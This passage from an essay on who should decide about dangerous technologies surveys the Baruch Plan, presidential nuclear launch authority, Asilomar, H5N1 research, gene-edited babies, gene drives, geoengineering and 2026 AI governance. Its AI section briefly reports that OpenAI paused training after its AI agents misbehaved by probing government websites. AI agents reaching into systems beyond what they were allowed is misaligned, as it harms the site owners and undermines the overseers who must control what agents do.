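This would suit Masley's pluralist democracy. The Catholics and the Muslims in his town could each have an AI that understood their faith, and neither group would have to outvote the other. But somebody has to speak for each community, and a teenager who doubts her parents' religion may not want an AI whose values her elders chose. Laukkonen and colleagues would also let individuals choose, but that helps her only if her community can't stop her from using a different system.

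The greater drawback is the loss of common standards. As with the governments that could each launch the planes, the chance that at least one community will wrongly allow its AI to help with something dangerous grows with the number of communities that set their own rules. Anyone who wants that help can go to the most permissive community. Peter and Devlin point out that models with freely available weights make it easier for communities to adapt AI to their needs. Such models also make it easier to remove a safety rule and harder for anyone to restore it.

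Laukkonen and colleagues say that AI should remain safe and cooperative whatever else a community wants from it. That implies a minimum standard for everyone, which no community can set alone. Each community could decide for itself about prayer and game characters, but they would still need a shared way to decide which AI abilities are too dangerous to allow anywhere.

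## Case histories: nuclear weapons, biology, climate engineering and AI

Governments have tried before to agree that a technology was too dangerous for any country to have. In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up to an international authority.

### The Baruch Plan

A group of advisers produced the most detailed plan, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer doing most of the drafting. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe it in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. A new United Nations authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, using fuel that experts wrongly thought nobody could turn into a weapon. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would have a big head start if the arrangement collapsed. The United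 States would hand over its bombs in stages.

President Harry Truman then picked Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States in the negotiations, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Truman gave him the power to make policy and soon regretted it. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, so he changed the plan. His version abolished the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to reveal anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue.

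The Soviet Union proposed instead that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, with each country punishing its own violators. In December 1946 Baruch's plan won ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan couldn't work without the Soviet Union, so the Soviet abstention amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

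Although twelve countries took part in the vote, very few people shaped the outcome. Stalin seems to have settled Soviet policy largely by himself. In Washington, General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project that built the bomb, had great influence because he controlled the secrets. Some scientists thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb fairly soon, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case. Groves thought it would take much longer, and Truman believed him. Even military planners didn't have the facts. One plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

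Pressure from American voters helped commit Truman to the principle of international control, but they had no single clear view for him to follow. In polls from September 1945, about 70% opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought other countries would soon make one. A month later, only 17% supported control through the Security Council, while 67% wanted the main powers to agree never to use the bomb.

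Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and would probably have happened without any one of them. They think Baruch's vanity and Groves's overconfidence both did harm. A humbler negotiator would still have faced the largest obstacles. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union's defences, and each government had reason to think that the other was negotiating for propaganda.

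### One person's authority to launch

The United States gave the president control of its nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025) shows in *All the King's Weapons* that this began as a way to prevent their use. Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima. Groves drafted it, the Secretary of War and the army's chief of staff approved it, and Truman heard the result over lunch on a ship. Groves later described Truman's part as "a decision not to upset the existing plans".

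The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready within about a week. The chief of staff wrote back that nobody was to drop it on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1948 he said that he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use an atomic bomb. This could have happened, because the bombs had no locks and anyone who held one could set it off. Truman dealt with the unilateralist's curse by making himself the only person who could authorize an atomic bombing.

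In the process, Britain lost its veto over American use of the bomb. Roosevelt had promised Churchill in 1943 that neither country would use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent, but that promise lapsed in 1946. Truman then refused to promise in writing that he would consult Britain, even though American bombers were arriving at British bases. In 1962 the United States and Britain told their NATO allies that they intended to consult them "if time permits".

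The main argument for sole authority today is speed. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, a president facing a missile attack might have less than ten minutes to decide. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president's order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects their doubts to lead more often to discussion and a changed order than to a refusal. Robert Kehler, who once commanded America's nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle he couldn't imagine senior officers simply carrying out an illegal order. Greg Weaver, another expert she interviewed, was more worried about a president who behaves erratically during a war, when many more orders would be legal.

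Officials have sometimes invented checks of their own. In 1974 the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, was worried about Richard Nixon's state of mind and told the military to come to him or to Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley asked officers to call him about any such order. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the authority to stop a launch. Their plans could have worked only if officers broke the rules for them, and a less scrupulous official could ask officers to do the same.

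The issue returned on 7 April 2026, during the war with Iran, when Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argues that the president should have to consult leaders of Congress before using nuclear weapons first, except in a declared war or when a nuclear attack is imminent. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argue that Trump has many of the psychological characteristics that could lead to unwise use. Anyone's psychology is hard to judge from a distance, but the case for a second opinion doesn't depend on this diagnosis, because any president might sometimes judge badly.

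The argument from speed is also weak for a first strike, since nobody has to launch one within ten minutes. If a president needed the consent of someone who would stop nine in ten mistaken first strikes, such strikes would be a tenth as common. An adviser whom the president can dismiss would probably stop fewer, which is a reason to choose someone from Congress. Requiring only consultation would be weaker still, because the president could hear the advice and launch anyway. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority. Several bills in Congress would restrict first use, but the president still decides alone.

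### Biologists who stopped, and then started again

Scientists have sometimes held back from risky research without a government forcing them to. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, an American biochemist, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and other leading researchers publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

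About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories took precautions that matched the danger. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the researchers it funded. The feared epidemics did not occur, and the agency later relaxed the rules.

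Voluntary restraint seems to have worked here, since any capable laboratory could have ignored the request, but the conditions were unusually good. Few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew each other, and most of the American ones depended on the same funder. Each also gave up little by pausing, as long as its rivals paused too.

The public had almost no part in the meeting, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had made public policy in private. The following year the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of local residents to study it. The residents could have blocked the work, but after listening to scientists for months they were about as permissive as the experts and recommended letting it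 continue with some extra safeguards.

Restraint was harder in 2011 because researchers had already done the experiments. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died. The teams wanted to publish, partly to help others recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses.

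An American biosecurity board, which could only advise, asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, flu researchers began a year-long pause in such experiments. A World Health Organization meeting, made up mostly of flu specialists, then favoured publishing in full. After seeing revised papers and new information, the American board also supported publication, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared that year, but the Dutch government first made Fouchier get an export licence, which he thought it had no right to demand.

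This would have gone badly even if everyone involved had meant well. The two sides disagreed about facts, such as how easily the virus would spread among people, and about how much risk the knowledge was worth. But many of the people judging the risk worked in a field that stood to gain from the research, and nobody represented the billions who might catch the virus. The most important decision came years earlier, when officials agreed to fund the experiments. To prevent the danger, a board should have seen the proposals then.

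### The edited babies

He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had helped create the first babies from gene-edited embryos, twin girls. A third child followed from another pregnancy. He had tried to make the children resistant to HIV, which their fathers carried. Clinics can already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm, so the children had little to gain, and the editing could have caused unintended genetic changes.

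He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Three years earlier, an international meeting of scientists had said that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy without good evidence of safety and broad agreement in society, and he had neither. A Chinese court found that he had forged ethical approval and sentenced him to three years in prison. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some advised him against them, but none raised the alarm in public.

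He could act because he had the skill and the money, and because people willing to object either lacked the power to stop him or didn't use it. The outcome was mostly due to moral failure, by him and perhaps by those who kept quiet. He had even helped write a list of ethical principles for editing embryos, including one that limited it to serious disease. Like the case of the Swiss leaders who took their followers' money after condemning it, his case shows that people's stated principles may say little about how they will act. He may also have assumed that others shared his values, since he seems to have expected praise. He told the Associated Press that society would decide what to do next, but by then the girls had been born and he had made the most important decision for everybody.

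### Mosquitoes in Burkina Faso

Releasing a living thing can be much harder to undo than publishing a paper. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 to provide "a touch of home" and some hunting. Many people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Gene drives would make such a release more powerful. Normally, an animal passes on each altered gene to about half of its offspring. With a gene drive, nearly all of them inherit it, so a change could spread through a whole species. Target Malaria, a research project funded mostly by American philanthropists, hopes to use gene drives to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria. The disease kills thousands of people in Burkina Faso every year, many of them small children.

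The project moved slowly. In 2019 it released several thousand sterile modified males in the village of Bana, after years of explaining its work to people there. In August 2025, with approval from the national biosafety agency, it released another kind of modified male near a different village. Neither kind had a gene drive. Within days the government suspended the work, and on 22 August it ended the whole project and ordered the remaining samples destroyed.

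A village, a regulator and a government could each refuse the project, and the government did. It was a military government that had taken power in a coup in 2022, and it gave little public explanation. Local campaigners had argued that foreigners were using Africans as test subjects and that nobody could foresee the effects on nature. False rumours about the project had also spread. It is therefore unclear how far the decision reflected different values, mistaken beliefs or political convenience.

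Giving the villages the final say might be enough for sterile mosquitoes, which soon die out, but a gene drive could spread to Mali or Ghana, whose people would also need a say. Stopping the research would also harm people if the gene drive would have worked. A child who dies of malaria in ten years' time has as much at stake as a farmer who fears for the local wildlife, but she can't take part in the decision.

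### Experiments with the climate

A Harvard team faced a similar dispute over stratospheric aerosols. It included David Keith, one of the three researchers who counted the states able to cool the planet. The team wanted to eventually release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how the dust behaved. In 2021 it planned a first flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing anything.

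The Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations in four countries, objected to the experiment. Nobody had consulted the Sámi, who have lived in the region for thousands of years, and the council thought the technology was too dangerous to develop. The Sámi had no legal veto, but the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew, the experiment's own advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had talked to people in Sweden, and Harvard abandoned the project in 2024.

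The test flight would have done no physical harm, so the objection was mainly about values and where the research might lead. Some will see the result as a proper use of influence by people whom scientists often ignore. Others will point out that the world lost some knowledge about a technology that somebody may use in an emergency. Both views can be right. The advisory committee sat in the United States and had no Sámi members, but asking the Sámi earlier would have taken little effort.

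The careful team that had set up a committee gave up, but people who don't ask permission are harder to stop. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launched two balloons in Mexico carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, too little to affect the climate. He had not consulted anyone or obtained government permission, and he had no instruments to check whether the gas reached the stratosphere. After the launches became known, Mexico said it would ban such experiments. The company continued its launches in the United States, selling "cooling credits" to customers who wanted to offset their emissions.

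Asking a small group can also be misleading. In 2012 a company put about 100 tonnes of iron into the Pacific off western Canada to feed plankton, hoping to bring back salmon and earn money for storing carbon. The Haida villagers of Old Massett had voted to pay for the project, though they shared the ocean with everyone else around it. Leaders of the wider Haida Nation later condemned the project.

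### AI in 2026

In July 2026, staff at AI companies wrote a letter asking for ways to control the pace of AI development. Two months later, Dario Amodei similarly argued in an essay that being able to slow progress deliberately would let safety research catch up. The staff couldn't make this happen themselves, and Amodei could slow only his own company.

Some companies did pause training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. In September it stopped more of its training after its AI agents misbehaved. The company said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

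These pauses show that a company can stop when it sees a danger. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what counted as safe and when to start again. Asilomar was also voluntary at first, but afterwards the main funder set rules that laboratories couldn't easily ignore.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on how those companies develop AI. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could make it harder for a company to deceive itself or others. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can still go ahead.

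The United States and China also began to talk, without other countries. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported plans for a channel to discuss AI incidents and for further meetings. These might keep a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but they don't limit what either country builds. A limit would face the same difficulty as the Baruch Plan, because each country would want to inspect the other more closely than it would let others inspect it.

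Elected legislators have had less effect so far. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create an agency to oversee it. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that pressure for such a law grew in November after Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that people might lose control of AI that improves itself and that the industry probably had to change course. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiated a wider agreement with China.

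Executives who say AI is moving too fast but keep building it may be weak-willed or insincere. Or they may think that stopping alone would be worse because a less careful rival would take the lead. If that is their reason, more self-control wouldn't help. An enforceable limit on everybody would help in all three cases, which is an argument for having one even if we can't tell what the executives think.

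Amodei told CBS that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by elected governments, but that it would take years. Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete, points out that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If both estimates are right, companies will have made the main choice before joint governance exists. Lovely asks what people would think of an entrepreneur who invented nuclear weapons and was merely open to letting governments have a say.

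Nuclear weapons are a useful but imperfect comparison for AI. Governments paid for the first atomic bombs and owned them from the start. Private companies develop most AI, and people already use it for ordinary work, so restricting it would mean giving up more. Zaidi and Dafoe add that it is easier to detect a nuclear test than to check what an AI developer is doing, and that the bomb had destroyed two cities before anyone negotiated over it. Supporters of an AI treaty have to persuade governments without such a demonstration.

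### The cases nobody records

These few cases are well known because something dramatic happened, while restraint is easy to miss. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might produce an enormous explosion. At first he resolved to tell nobody, and other physicists may have done the same. We know about his silence because he broke it when war began, fearing that Germany would build a bomb. Someone who kept such a secret for life would not appear in any history, so a collection of famous cases probably makes people look more reckless than they are.

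We also can't see what would have happened otherwise. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this doesn't show that sole authority is safe. If the chance of use had been 1% every year, there would still have been a 44% chance (0.99⁸¹) of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without it. Over the next century, the same yearly risk would make use more likely than not. A risk of 5% a year is hard to believe, since the chance of 81 years without use would then have been under 2%, but we can't tell from the record whether the system is very safe or moderately dangerous.

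Deciding which failing caused an outcome is also partly guesswork. Baruch's vanity is memorable, and historians have his letters and other people's complaints about him, but they have much less evidence of what the key Soviet officials feared.

### When leaders die in office

Studying many countries at once and looking for changes that happened by chance can avoid some of these problems. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) used the deaths of national leaders to test whether individual leaders affect economic growth, and whether they affect it more where they have more power.

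A simple comparison of good and bad leaders wouldn't work, because a struggling economy can bring down a government. Jones and Olken therefore looked at 57 leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000 from natural causes or accidents. They left out assassinations, which might be a response to economic trouble. Then they proceeded as follows:

1. They compared a country's average growth in the five years before the death with its average in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself.
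2. They calculated how much growth in that country would usually change between two such periods anyway.
3. They divided the size of the actual changes by the size of the usual ones, after squaring both, and averaged the results. If leaders made no difference, this ratio would be about 1.

The ratio was 1.31 for all leaders and 1.62 for autocrats. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect for leaders of democracies. We can also use the ratio to estimate how much a leader matters. Suppose that growth normally varies by σ percentage points from year to year, and that a leader who is one standard deviation better than average raises it by θ points. If each leader's quality is unrelated to the last one's, the ratio over five-year periods should be 1 + 5θ²/σ². In these countries σ was about 6, so θ is 6 × √(0.31/5), or about 1.5 points a year. For autocrats it is about 2.1. Ten years under an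 autocrat one standard deviation better or worse than average would therefore make a country roughly a fifth richer or poorer than it would have been.

Some of the changes in growth were large. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash. Among autocrats, the effects were strongest in countries without political parties or a legislature to restrain the ruler. When Jones and Olken repeated the analysis as if the leaders had died five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should if the deaths were responsible.

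On average, though, growth neither rose nor fell when a leader died. Autocrats were sometimes much better than their successors and sometimes much worse. This fits the idea that concentrating power is a gamble, but it doesn't show that autocrats do worse on average. A country that could reliably choose good autocrats might do very well.

These findings may not apply to dangerous technology. Economic growth is a poor measure of a leader's judgment about gene drives or nuclear weapons. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are so rare that their method could easily have missed a change. Democracies and autocracies also differ in how they choose leaders and how easily they remove bad ones, so limits on power may be only part of the explanation. In the poorest countries, leaders had no detectable effect on average, possibly because their governments were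 too weak to carry out their plans.

It would also be hard to pick the good autocrats. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated individual leaders' effects on economic growth and found that few were statistically significant. Growth depends on so many other things that even years in office don't reveal much about a leader's ability. Someone who wanted to put a ruler in charge of a technology because her country had prospered would have trouble telling whether she was skilled or lucky.
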